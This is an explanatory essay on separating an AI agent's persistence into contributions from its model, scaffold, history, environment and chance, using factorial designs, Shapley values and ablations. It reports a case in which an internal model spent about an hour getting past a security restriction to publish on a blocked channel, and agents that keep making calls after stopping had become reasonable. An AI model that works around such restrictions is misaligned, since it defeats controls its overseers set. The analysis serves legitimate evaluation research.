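# How experiments trace an AI agent's persistence to its model, its scaffold or its training data

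## What persistence is and where it could come from

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model's text output can operate tools such as a command line or a web browser. Persistence means continuing to work toward an outcome after an attempt fails or is blocked, either by repeating the attempt or by trying another route. Developers want some persistence because software often fails in small ways, but they worry that an agent that keeps pushing at an obstacle may end up doing things nobody authorised. In both cases, it matters where the behaviour comes from. It may come from the trained model, the program around it, or the text accumulated during the run, and someone who sees only the finished log often cannot tell which.

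People used persistence as evidence of what lies behind an action long before computers existed. In *The Principles of Psychology*, completed in 1890, the American psychologist William James (1918) wanted a mark that separates purposive action from mechanical events. He compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever without passing round its edge. Romeo moves toward Juliet just as directly, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds a way round. Air bubbles rising under an upturned jar stay lodged there, while a frog in the same place explores until it finds the rim. James described the frog's behaviour as "the fixed end, the varying means", and he took the pursuit of ends and the choice of means as his criterion of mind.

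Romeo and the filings behave alike while the path is clear, but an obstacle helps distinguish the two explanations. If a movement is a fixed response to a stimulus, it should continue without effect when blocked, whereas if it depends on its result, the missing result should lead to something new. Pflüger and Lewes, whom James cites, reasoned this way about a headless frog. When acid is put on its right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot, and if that foot is amputated, it will often use the left. They argued that a mere trigger would only have made the frog swing the stump. James declined to judge whether they had done justice to the evidence, and a few pages later he compared the movements of a frog reduced to its spinal cord with those of a jumping-jack. He also noted that acts that begin in conscious intelligence can become automatic through habit.

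Researchers still treat persistence as a sign of a goal, though it can also come from habit. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) cite a test of human persistence in which people rearrange letters into words, and some sets of letters have no solution. Their task for language models has the agent stack 15 blocks. The tower falls at a preset height, and the agent can rebuild it or quit. They regard rebuilding as a natural sign of goal-directedness. In another task, the agent could measure a block as often as it liked, and weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same output. The researchers warn that counting measurements does not distinguish this repetition from deliberate effort. Whether persistence in software implies a goal depends partly on what produces it, and identifying the possible causes requires knowing how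 an agent runs.

### From one model call to an agent

A language model takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Software first turns the input into tokens, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. From these tokens and its weights (the numbers that training has fixed) the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the input and repeats the step until the reply is complete. If h is the input and y₁, …, yₙ are the tokens of a reply, the probability of that reply is

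P(y₁, …, yₙ | h) = P(y₁ | h) × P(y₂ | h, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | h, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Because the tokens come from random draws, the same input can lead to different replies. Apart from the draws, the formula includes only h and the weights. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Codex keeps its requests stateless, as Bolin explains, so an earlier failure can affect the next reply only if the next input contains some trace of it.

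The scaffold, the program around the model, does everything else. Engineers also call it the harness. The Codex scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (the restricted area in which commands run), the current folder and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a shell command. If the reply is a tool call, the scaffold runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model. An agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times for a single user request. When the prompt grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items representing the conversation so far. The loop ends when the model sends a message without a tool call.

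That stopping rule is a design decision, and other designers have made a different one. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents in deliberately broken environments. In its basic set-up, a run ends when the agent calls a tool named task_complete, has used 80 steps, or has sent three replies in a row without a tool call. Suppose a model with the same weights is run in both scaffolds, and in each it answers a failed command with one sentence saying that it cannot continue. Codex ends the turn, and a reader of the log would conclude that the agent gave up. The other scaffold calls the model again, and the log may then show another attempt.

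### One failed download, several explanations

For example, a user asks a coding agent to run a program's tests, but the machine lacks a package the program needs. On the first call, the model outputs an install command. The scaffold runs it, the download fails, and the scaffold appends the error to the history. On the second call, the model outputs the same command pointed at a mirror, a server that holds copies of the same packages, but this fails too. On the third call, with both failures in its input, the model outputs commands that build the package from a copy of its source code. The build works, the tests run, and the agent reports back.

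This case clearly meets James's criterion, since the end stays fixed while the means vary. But quite different processes could produce the same log.

The weights might give a high probability to some alternative route whenever the input ends in a failed install, which is what people usually mean when they call a model persistent. The training data (the texts, demonstrations and rewarded episodes from which the model learned) shaped those weights and can affect a run only through them. Chen and colleagues suspect that over-persistence is a side effect of training coding agents partly with rewards for patches that pass tests. That is plausible, but their experiments compared finished models and did not vary how the models were trained.

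Persistence could also come from the scaffold. It might contain an instruction to keep going until the tests pass, or a rule that answers every failed install by switching to a mirror, in which case the model had no part in the second attempt. Even text that nobody meant as encouragement can change a model's decision, though the effect varies between models. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) asked models what to do after a tool call had timed out. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose "retry" 17 to 27 percentage points less often when it was listed first, with most of the drop on two of the four tasks. Another test involved a key that makes it safe to repeat a request because the server can recognise the duplicate. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when a superfluous second key was described as "Alternative key string", but in 10 of 40 when it was described as "Candidate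 recovery key". Two sibling models reused the valid key in all 40.

Persistence could also come from the conversation history. By the third call, the input contains two failed attempts, and the second is an example of responding to failure with a new attempt. A model that tends to continue the patterns in its input might keep trying for that reason alone. The history can also lead an agent to repeat the same attempt. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), a mostly theoretical paper, quotes a practitioner's anecdote about a familiar problem, in which agents kept returning to a bad address after an early error stayed in the conversation.

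Persistence could also come from the environment. The first error message might have named the mirror, or the network might have recovered by itself, so that any second attempt would have worked. Chen and colleagues made the situation harsher in 33 of their tasks by removing a package and leaving no offline way to get it back. An agent with the same tendencies would leave a short log in the easier environments and could leave a very long one in theirs.

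Because of the random draws, the same model can persist in one run and stop in another. A hypothetical model that reroutes with probability 0.6 after each failure, and otherwise stops, would reroute after both failures in 36 per cent of runs (0.6 × 0.6) and stop at the first in 40 per cent. Someone who saw one run of each kind might well think they came from different models.

### Telling the kinds of persistence apart

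People use the word "persistent" for several patterns that look alike in a log but may have largely unrelated causes.

| Pattern | In the package example | Observable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The agent sends the same install command again | Share of failed calls that the agent repeats with the same tool and the same arguments |
| Rerouting | The agent tries the mirror, then the source code | Share of failed calls after which the agent tries something different toward the same outcome |
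| Refusal to stop | The agent goes on after its own results show that it needs outside help | Number of calls after that point; share of runs that end only at the step limit |
| Length of run | The whole job takes sixty calls, with or without failures | Total calls, or time elapsed |

Repetition is the easiest form of persistence to measure, since a program can compare two commands character by character. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in a simulated computer system whose tools had meaningless names. In one condition, each valid call had a 15 per cent chance of returning a timeout. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the call immediately after 71.8 per cent of these timeouts, while the much weaker GPT-OSS 20B never did. Repeating the call was the right response because the timeouts were random, so repetition doesn't always mean that an agent is failing to adapt.

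Identifying rerouting requires judging whether a new action still serves the original outcome. The coding scheme in *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, has separate labels for an unchanged retry, a retry with adjusted parameters, a switch of tool and a change of strategy. The mirror would probably count as an adjusted parameter and the source build as a change of strategy. One of the scheme's labels is hard to use in a study of persistence because it covers both agents that gave up and agents stuck in a loop, which are opposites in such a study. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) counts a retry or an alternative only if it can still move the task forward, and excludes waiting, logging and calling in a human. An agent that reports the failed download and asks for network access has not rerouted, although its response is sensible.

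Measuring refusal to stop requires defining when stopping became reasonable, which Chen and colleagues do with written rules for each kind of fault. For the missing package, the log must contain the import error and a failed attempt to install or download the package. The researchers call the step at which the evidence is complete t* and count the tool calls after it. On faults that only outside help could remove, agents reached t* after 7.5 steps on average and then made another 38.9 calls. In 34.0 per cent of runs, they continued until the scaffold stopped them. The agents could have ended the run honestly at any time by marking the work as unverified.

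Chen and colleagues then added a tool for handing the problem to a human and instructions for using it. With the weights unchanged, the share of runs that the scaffold had to cut off fell to 6.7 per cent and the calls after t* to 17.5. The share fell by 73.3 percentage points for Kimi K2.5, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra had never reached the limit even without the tool. Both the model and the scaffold therefore contribute to persistence. Because the tool and the instructions were added together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

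Run length is the weakest of the measures. In Toh and colleagues' system, Gemini 3.1 Pro took about 25 actions to complete five tasks when the tools had ordinary names, about 81 when the names were scrambled, and about 152 when a quarter of the scrambled names also changed between tasks. These are averages over successful runs of one model. The changes made the work harder, and the longer runs are not evidence that the agent became more persistent.

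The patterns can even rank two models in opposite orders, so saying that one model is more persistent than another means little without naming the measure. In the condition with random timeouts, GPT-5.4 eventually repeated 58.6 per cent of the calls that had timed out, compared with 18.7 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But across all the scrambled conditions, GPT-5.4 failed episodes only by quitting, while Gemini 3.5 Flash failed them only by running out of steps. Toh and colleagues ran only 20 episodes per condition, so the percentages are imprecise, but the reversal is too large to attribute to the small sample.

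### OpenAI's more persistent model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) makes a claim of this kind about an internal model trained for long-running tasks. According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their environment, while this one often kept trying. In the main example, from an internal evaluation, the model's own instructions named an internal channel for publishing a result, but the benchmark's instructions named a public one, which a security restriction blocked. The model worked for about an hour to get past the restriction, then published the result there. Earlier models gave up on that part of the task. OpenAI later paused access to the model because of this and similar incidents.

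In the table's terms, this looks like rerouting combined with refusal to stop. The hour measures only duration, and OpenAI does not report the number of attempts.

OpenAI attributes the difference to the model, and it may be right. But it does not say in its account whether the earlier models ran in the same scaffold, with the same prompts and time limit. A company that builds a model for very long tasks has good reason to give it a generous time limit and a scaffold that can handle a long history. If the earlier models had a shorter limit or a less capable scaffold, some of them would have stopped sooner regardless of their weights.

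The persistence may also have come from the text in the model's context. The benchmark's instructions told the model to publish in public, and a model that followed the other instruction would have had no reason to try to get around the restriction. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that after training against this the model stayed aligned for longer. Some of what looks like determination could therefore be the model losing track of an instruction after many steps, although OpenAI does not offer this as an explanation of the incident.

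Even if the weights explain everything, they could do so through the model's skill or its inclination to continue. OpenAI writes that the earlier models "did not manage to find vulnerabilities". An agent may give up because it lacks the skill to think of another route, not because it is less inclined to continue. In the package example, a model that had never learned to build from source would stop at the mirror however strongly its training favoured carrying on.

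Persistence could also come from chance. OpenAI says the model "often" kept trying, which suggests more than one such episode, but it doesn't report how many runs the new model or the earlier ones had. When it later replayed some of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, to test new safeguards, it cautioned that a replay might go differently because of randomness and because it could not reconstruct the environments perfectly.

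## What it means to attribute persistence to one part

OpenAI attributed its agent's hour-long attempt to the new model. An attribution of this kind implies a comparison: with a different model and everything else unchanged, the agent would have given up sooner. To test it, one has to decide what "everything else" contains. For an AI agent the list is short enough to write as an equation:

Y = f(W, S, H, E, U).

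Y is 1 if the agent makes another attempt after a failure and 0 if it does not. W stands for the model's weights, S for the scaffold, H for the history in the model's input, E for the environment and U for chance, mostly the random draws of tokens. A single run yields only a 0 or a 1, so researchers repeat it many times with W, S, H and E fixed. The average of Y over those runs is the persistence rate.

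The scaffold can affect Y in several ways. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, divides a scaffold into three procedures. One builds the model's input, one carries out the action and updates the stored state, and one ends the run.

Unlike the other inputs, the history comes mostly from the agent's own earlier steps. A researcher studying one decision can treat the history as fixed, but over a whole run the history depends on the weights, the scaffold, the environment and chance.

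### Why training data is not a sixth input

The equation has no term for training data because the data acts earlier, when it shapes the weights. One could write the weights as W = g(D, R), where D is the data and R is everything else about the training, such as the algorithm and the random starting values. If two training runs produced identical weights, the agents would behave identically in the same scaffold, even if the training data differed.

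Statisticians call two factors crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other, and nested if each level of one belongs to a single level of the other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses both ideas to analyse agent leaderboards. Each task belongs to one benchmark, so tasks are nested in benchmarks, while models and scaffolds are at least partly crossed, because many models have run in more than one scaffold. Researchers could cross model and scaffold completely if someone paid for the runs. But nobody can keep a set of weights and change the data that produced it, because each set comes from one training run.

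It makes no sense to divide the credit for persistence between a model and its training data. If rewards for passing tests made the weights persistent, the persistence is due to both the rewards and the weights, just as a fire can be due to both a spark and the person who struck it. People who ask whether the model or the data is responsible can instead ask which training produced the disposition. Answering that requires comparing checkpoints, which are versions of the weights saved at different stages of training.

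Developers can still vary the ingredients of training independently. A developer could train four models: one with demonstrations of recovery from errors, one with rewards for passing tests, one with both and one with neither. The developer could then compare them to measure what each ingredient adds to persistence. Testing Chen and colleagues' suspicion about test-based rewards would require roughly this kind of experiment.

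Data can also reach an agent through its prompt rather than its weights. Some scaffolds use few-shot prompting, which places worked examples in the prompt. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that the official few-shot agent for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, loads demonstrations that overlap with the benchmark's test set. If such demonstrations showed an agent trying again after errors, they might make any model more persistent, and removing them would be an ordinary change to the scaffold.

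### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher has two checkpoints of one model and two scaffolds. The base checkpoint has only learned to predict text, while the reinforcement-trained checkpoint has also been trained with rewards for successful outcomes. The first scaffold, a plain loop, ends the run when the model replies without a tool call. The second answers such a reply with "continue" and calls the model once more. The researcher runs each checkpoint in each scaffold on the task with the missing package and counts how often the agent tries again after the download fails. The counts in this example are invented.

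| | Plain loop | Loop with "continue" message |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Reinforcement-trained checkpoint | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The full system persists in 90 per cent of runs and the bare one in 10 per cent, so the two parts together account for a difference of 80 percentage points. One way to measure each part's contribution is to remove it from the full system. Going back to the base checkpoint lowers the rate from 90 to 30 per cent, an effect of 60 points. Removing the message lowers it from 90 to 40 per cent, an effect of 50 points. The two effects sum to 110 points, which is 30 more than the difference between the full and bare systems.

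The researcher could instead start from the bare system and add one part at a time. Reinforcement training then raises the rate by 0.30 and the message raises it by 0.20, which leaves 0.30 of the difference unexplained. A team that only removes parts would disagree with a team that only adds them about the size of both effects, although neither has made a mistake. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same double counting among the steps of a single run.

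The disagreement arises because the effect of each part depends on whether the other is present. The interaction measures by how much:

0.90 − 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.30.

Reinforcement training adds 0.60 with the message and 0.30 without it. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 0.30. The difference between the message's effects on the two checkpoints (0.50 and 0.20) is also 0.30. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives this formula for trials in which patients receive one treatment, another, both or neither.

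An interaction can appear even if reinforcement training did not teach the model to respond to the word "continue", because the second scaffold also gives the model another call, and so another random draw. If the message did nothing except allow one more independent draw at the same rate, the trained checkpoint would persist in 1 − 0.60² = 64 per cent of runs and the base checkpoint in 1 − 0.90² = 19 per cent. The interaction would then be 0.15, half of the invented value. To separate the effect of the word from that of the extra call, the researcher would need a third scaffold that makes the extra call without the word.

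Interactions can also reverse an effect. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) found that adding a self-evaluation prompt to a tool-using agent lowered its score on a question-answering task by 0.072 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and raised it by 0.072 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Each comparison used a single random seed and 100 questions, so the exact symmetry is a coincidence. Still, averaging over the two models would suggest that the prompt has no effect.

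### Sharing the credit

Developers often want one number for each part, and the Shapley value provides it. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a coalition's winnings among its members. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that part is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the parts to the bare system. Reinforcement training adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes after the message, so its Shapley value is 0.45. The message adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes after training, so its value is 0.35. The two values sum to 0.80, which is the difference between the results of the bare and full systems.

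The calculation needs a measurement for every combination of parts, and each new part doubles the number of combinations. For five parts, Liu had to test 32 versions of the agent.

The Shapley value is a convention for sharing credit, and the fact that the shares add up to the total doesn't make it a measurement of how much each part did. The 0.30 of interaction belongs to the two parts jointly. The averaging gives half to each because it weights both orders equally, and nothing in the agent corresponds to that choice. The result also depends on what counts as a part. The "continue" feature consists of a stored sentence and a rule that sends it, and neither does anything without the other. If the researcher lists these as two parts, with reinforcement training as a third, the same four rates give training 0.40 instead of 0.45, and the scaffold's pieces together also receive 0.40. Training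 no longer has the larger share, even though the agent is the same.

The 2025 paper *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* assigns Shapley values to an agent's planning, reasoning and action modules and compares those values with scores from a language model acting as judge. On algebra problems, the correlations were 0.81, 0.77 and 0.67. These results give some support for using Shapley values as a rough guide to which modules are good, but they don't show how to divide an effect that two parts produce only together.

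The geneticist Richard Lewontin thought it was impossible in principle to divide an effect between causes that interact. His 1974 essay *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count the bricks each laid. But if one man prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks does not show who contributed more. A model and its scaffold are more like the second pair. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of agents that reproduce scientific results, concludes that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable", because the scaffold limits the available solutions and the model determines how well the agent uses them.

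Lewontin's objection does not rule out asking what would happen if one part changed. The table of four rates shows the result of every change it covers. A reader can also calculate any Shapley value from the table, but cannot recover the table from the Shapley values, because many different tables give 0.45 and 0.35.

### Interactions depend on the scale

The calculations so far subtract one rate from another. Many statistical models instead use odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. In the plain loop, reinforcement training raises the odds of persistence from 1/9 (a rate of 0.10) to 2/3 (a rate of 0.40), which multiplies them by 6. With the message, it raises them from 3/7 (a rate of 0.30) to 9 (a rate of 0.90), which multiplies them by 21. The natural logarithms of these factors, 1.79 and 3.04, are the effects of training in log-odds. The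 interaction is the difference between them, 1.25, which is still positive.

The interaction changes direction when it is measured with ratios of the persistence rates. Training multiplies the rate by 4 in the plain loop but only by 3 with the message. The ratio formula in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives 0.90 × 0.10 / (0.40 × 0.30) = 0.75, and anything below 1 counts as a negative interaction. So whether the message strengthens or weakens the effect of training depends on the scale, even though the four rates are the same.

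This happens because two independent effects combine to a different total on each scale. If the effects simply added, the full system would persist at a rate of 0.60. If they added in log-odds, the rate would be 0.72. If they multiplied, it would have to be 1.20, which is impossible. A measured rate of 0.72 would show an interaction of 0.12 on the additive scale and none in log-odds. Choosing the scale well does not remove the problem. As *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out, if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both.

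The best scale depends on the use. Differences in rates are better for estimating how many runs will contain an unauthorised attempt, because they convert directly into numbers of runs. Log-odds are more useful for comparing models whose rates are close to 0 or 1, where there is little room for a difference. Hardy and colleagues compute their variance components in log-odds, whereas Wang and colleagues use raw scores, so their figures are not directly comparable.

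### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

Removing a part from the full system tests whether that part is necessary for persistence, which it is if the persistence stops. Adding the part to the bare system tests whether it is sufficient, which it is if the system then persists.

In the package example, the final build from source code needed both weights that could produce the right commands and a scaffold that called the model a third time, so neither was sufficient by itself.

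Alternatively, the scaffold and the model may each have been enough to cause the agent's earlier switch to a mirror. Suppose the scaffold has a rule for making this switch, but the model would have tried the mirror without it. The agent will still try the mirror if one researcher deletes the rule, or if another keeps the rule and replaces the model. If each researcher reports only their own experiment, readers may conclude that neither the scaffold nor the model mattered. To find the redundancy, a researcher has to delete the rule and replace the model in the same experiment.

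The Shapley value is one half for each part in both cases, so it does not distinguish them. It averages what a part contributes when added first and when added last. In the source build, each part contributes nothing if added first and everything if added last, and in the mirror the reverse is true. The interaction is +1 for the source build and −1 for the mirror, so it does distinguish them.

In real agents, one part is rarely strictly necessary or sufficient for persistence. In the invented table, the base checkpoint still persists in 30 per cent of runs with the message, so reinforcement training is not strictly necessary. Reinforcement training on its own reaches only 40 per cent, so it is far from sufficient. It is usually more useful to ask how much persistence remains without a part and how much appears with that part alone.

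### Total and direct effects

A change to the weights can affect a decision directly, or it can affect what the agent did earlier and so change the history on which the decision depends. The total effect includes both. To measure it, a researcher runs each checkpoint from the start, lets it build its own history and compares the persistence rates. A controlled direct effect is the difference that remains when the researcher fixes the history. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, defines it for a treatment with two levels and an intermediate variable held at m. With two checkpoints, w₁ and w₀, and a history h, the formula becomes

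CDE(h) = E[Y(w₁, h) − Y(w₀, h)],

where E stands for the average over chance.

The total effect and the controlled direct effect can differ greatly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reinforcement-trained checkpoint runs the installer with detailed output turned on and the base checkpoint does not. The detailed output shows that a copy of the source code is on the disk. After the download fails, the trained checkpoint builds from source in 70 per cent of runs and the base checkpoint in 20 per cent, so the total effect of the training is 0.50. When the researcher gives both checkpoints the same history, each builds from source in 70 per cent of runs if the history contains the detailed output and in 20 per cent if it contains the shorter output, so the controlled direct effect is zero for both histories.

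In this case, reinforcement training made the agent more persistent by making the model gather more information before the failure, which led to the further attempt. It did not make the model more inclined to continue after a given failure. A developer who wanted less persistence would not need to train the model to give up sooner, because changing how it calls the installer would be enough.

*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) advises against subtracting the direct effect from the total as a general way to calculate an indirect effect, as one might do with the missing 0.50. The controlled direct effect of one factor can vary with the level at which the researcher holds a second factor, even if the first has no influence on the second. In the two-by-two table, reinforcement training does not alter the scaffold, but its effect with the scaffold held fixed is 0.30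 in one column and 0.60 in the other. Subtracting either number from a total would give an "indirect effect" even though training does not act through the scaffold.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) presents a better definition, the natural indirect effect, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised. It is the change in the outcome when the treatment stays at its old level but the intermediate variable takes the value it would have had under the new one. *A First Course in Causal Inference* objects that no physical experiment can observe some of the outcomes such definitions need, because a patient cannot go untreated and also have the blood pressure that the treatment would have caused. The objection has less force for software, because a researcher can record the trained checkpoint's history as text and give it to the base checkpoint, provided that the files and processes it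 refers to are also in the right state. In the example, the base checkpoint with the trained checkpoint's history builds from source in 70 per cent of runs instead of 20, so the natural indirect effect is the whole 0.50.

### Shares of variance

Many studies report what share of the variation in scores comes from the model and what share from the scaffold. In the invented table, the checkpoints average 0.20 and 0.65 across scaffolds, and the scaffolds average 0.25 and 0.60 across checkpoints. If the four cells count equally, the checkpoint accounts for about 58 per cent of the variance, the scaffold for 35 per cent and the interaction for 6 per cent. This split could be read as showing that persistence comes mainly from the model.

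Now suppose that the researcher had replaced the base checkpoint with a second reinforcement-trained one, which persists at a rate of 0.35 in the plain loop and 0.85 with the message. The model's share falls to 1 per cent and the scaffold's rises to 99 per cent. The first trained checkpoint's weights and rates are the same as before, and so are the scaffolds. The shares change only because the researcher compared that checkpoint with a different one.

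Lewontin made this argument about genes and environments. A gene may account for little of the variance in a population because it has little effect or because nearly everyone carries the same version, and we can't tell which from the share of variance alone. He also warned against reading a share as the amount of variation that would disappear if its source were held constant. In the invented table, the variance over the four cells is 0.087. If everyone switched to the scaffold with the message, the scaffold would no longer add variation, but the variance between the two checkpoints would be 0.090, slightly higher than the original total.

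The same thing happens with measured data, though the available studies measure success at tasks, not persistence. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 software-repair tasks. On average, changing the scaffold produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. But they deliberately chose models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, and built scaffolds ranging from a minimal loop without retries to one with checks, recovery and rollback. Those choices nearly guaranteed a high ratio. Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to models of comparable ability and do not claim that the ratio is universal.

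Wang and colleagues compared five models in five scaffolds and found ratios below 1 in all four of their medical environments, meaning that the model mattered more than the scaffold. In the environment that required finding facts in long patient histories, the ratio was 0.64. When they kept only three of the five models, with the same scaffolds, tasks and runs, it rose to 1.45, meaning that the scaffold mattered more.

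The scaffold's average effect can also account for a small share of the variation because large effects on different tasks cancel out. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed 60,112 yes-or-no safety outcomes. The average effect of the scaffold explained little of the variance, and the interaction between scaffold and benchmark explained about 3.2 times as much. A scaffold that increased persistence on some tasks and reduced it on others could similarly appear to have little effect.

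To credit persistence to a model in general, and not just to that model in one scaffold, a researcher needs to test it in more scaffolds; adding tasks may not help. Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably nine benchmarks rank agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models, because an advantage that a model has in only one scaffold counts as error when ranking models. Each benchmark had results from only two or three scaffolds. They estimated that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10.

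## Swapping and stripping the scaffold

To find out how much of an agent's persistence comes from its scaffold, researchers can swap the scaffold or strip it. In a swap, they run the same model in a different scaffold. This shows whether the scaffold matters for that model, but two scaffolds usually differ in too many details to tell which one made the difference. Stripping, which engineers call ablation, can identify the detail because researchers remove or disable one part of the scaffold and leave the rest alone.

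### Parts that can keep an agent going

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, divides the scaffold into six components: the interface that delivers observations, the context manager that builds the model's input, the control loop, the available actions, the stored state, and the checks on the agent's work. Most of these components can contribute to an agent's persistence.

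| Part | How it can create persistence | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic retry | The scaffold repeats a failed call without calling the model | Send the first error straight to the model |
| "Continue" message | The scaffold calls the model again after a reply without a tool call | End the run there, or make the extra call without the message |
| Blocked or missing stop action | The agent cannot end the run, or the scaffold rejects its attempt to end it | Provide a stop action that always works |
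| Memory | Stored notes and plans let the agent resume the task after a failure | Turn the memory off, or replace the notes with neutral text of the same length |
| Verifier | The scaffold checks the work and returns any failures to the model | Run the same checks but withhold the results |
| Extra tools | The agent has another route when one fails | Remove one tool and keep the others |

Automatic retries are easy to mistake for decisions by the model. If the scaffold sends a failed install command three more times, the log contains four attempts, but the model chose only the first. Removing the retries may make the model look more persistent, because it must then handle brief network faults that the scaffold used to handle for it. A study of persistence should therefore count the model's decisions separately from the scaffold's calls.

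Chen and colleagues took the opposite approach to testing the stop action by adding an easier way out, a tool for handing a problem to a human. They added instructions along with the tool, so to separate the two effects they would also have needed one version of the scaffold with only the tool and another with only the instructions.

A verifier can make an agent continue when it would otherwise have stopped. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for small models that run on a laptop. When the model claims to have finished, the scaffold checks the working folder and rejects the claim if the checks fail. Wang and Huang switched off five of the six interventions that act at this point and ran each version three times on 18 tasks that they had not used in designing the scaffold. The score for the finished files, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.152 (95 per cent confidence interval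 0.064 to 0.246). Telling the model in the task text to check its work did not close the gap. Wang and Huang were testing their own scaffold, and they measured the quality of the files, not how often the model tried again. But a rejected claim leads to more work, so some of the gain probably came from added persistence.

Removing a tool can also mislead. A coding agent without network access cannot try a download mirror, so it reroutes less even if the model is just as inclined to look for a workaround. How the agent uses its remaining tools is better evidence of that inclination. Having fewer tools does not always weaken an agent. Zhang and colleagues list a case where the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, and its success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent.

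Standing instructions can also make an agent stop. AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then withheld answers even when they had found the right information, because they were not sure it was sufficient. A researcher who saw only the empty answers might think these models give up easily.

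An ablation is informative only if the part was active and the switch turns it off completely. Wang and Huang built ten tasks to trigger every mechanism in their scaffold, but three mechanisms still did nothing. Removing any of those three would not have changed the results on these tasks, though it might on others. When they audited a release of their software, they also found an ablation switch that disabled only one branch of the mechanism against repeated actions. An experiment using that switch would have compared the full scaffold with one that still contained part of the mechanism under test.

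### Running every model in every scaffold

Zhang and colleagues recommend that a crossed design use at least two models and two scaffolds, and keep the tasks, execution environment, scoring and stopping rules the same throughout.

The researcher first decides how to measure persistence, since the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In the package example, the measure could be whether the agent tries another way to get the package after the first download fails. Choosing the measure before the runs prevents anyone from later picking the one with the most striking result.

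The researcher then gives every combination of model and scaffold the same tasks, starting files and faults. Equal budgets are harder to arrange, because a limit on steps favours scaffolds that do more in one step and a limit on total time favours fast models. Zhang and colleagues allowed 50 steps per run and 120 seconds per step. Under a 50-step limit, an agent that would have gone on for 200 steps looks as persistent as one that would have stopped at 51. Reporting results at several limits would show whether the ranking depends on the limit. The stopping rule should be the same for every combination unless it is the part under test.

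Each combination of model and scaffold needs several runs per task because chance alone changes many outcomes. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) ran three GPT-5.6 models twice on 87 command-line tasks under the same conditions. Depending on the model, between 16 and 19 tasks passed in exactly one of the two runs. If the two runs had used different scaffolds, these differences would have looked like scaffold effects.

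Finally, the researcher compares the scaffolds within each task and only then averages over tasks. Tasks usually differ much more than scaffolds do, and pairing keeps the differences between tasks out of the comparison. Suppose that there are n tasks with one run in each scaffold, and that the agent persists on b of them only in scaffold A and on c of them only in scaffold B. The difference between the two persistence rates is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about

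√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Tasks on which the agent behaves the same way in both scaffolds add nothing to the difference. The same formula works for success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested a model called Inkling on 642 programming tasks in two scaffolds, mini-swe-agent and Pi. Inkling solved 64 tasks only in mini-swe-agent and 27 only in Pi, a difference of 37/642, or 5.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would give a standard error of 1.9 points. When there are several runs per task, the researcher averages each task's runs within each scaffold before taking the difference.

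### A benchmark on which the scaffold hardly mattered

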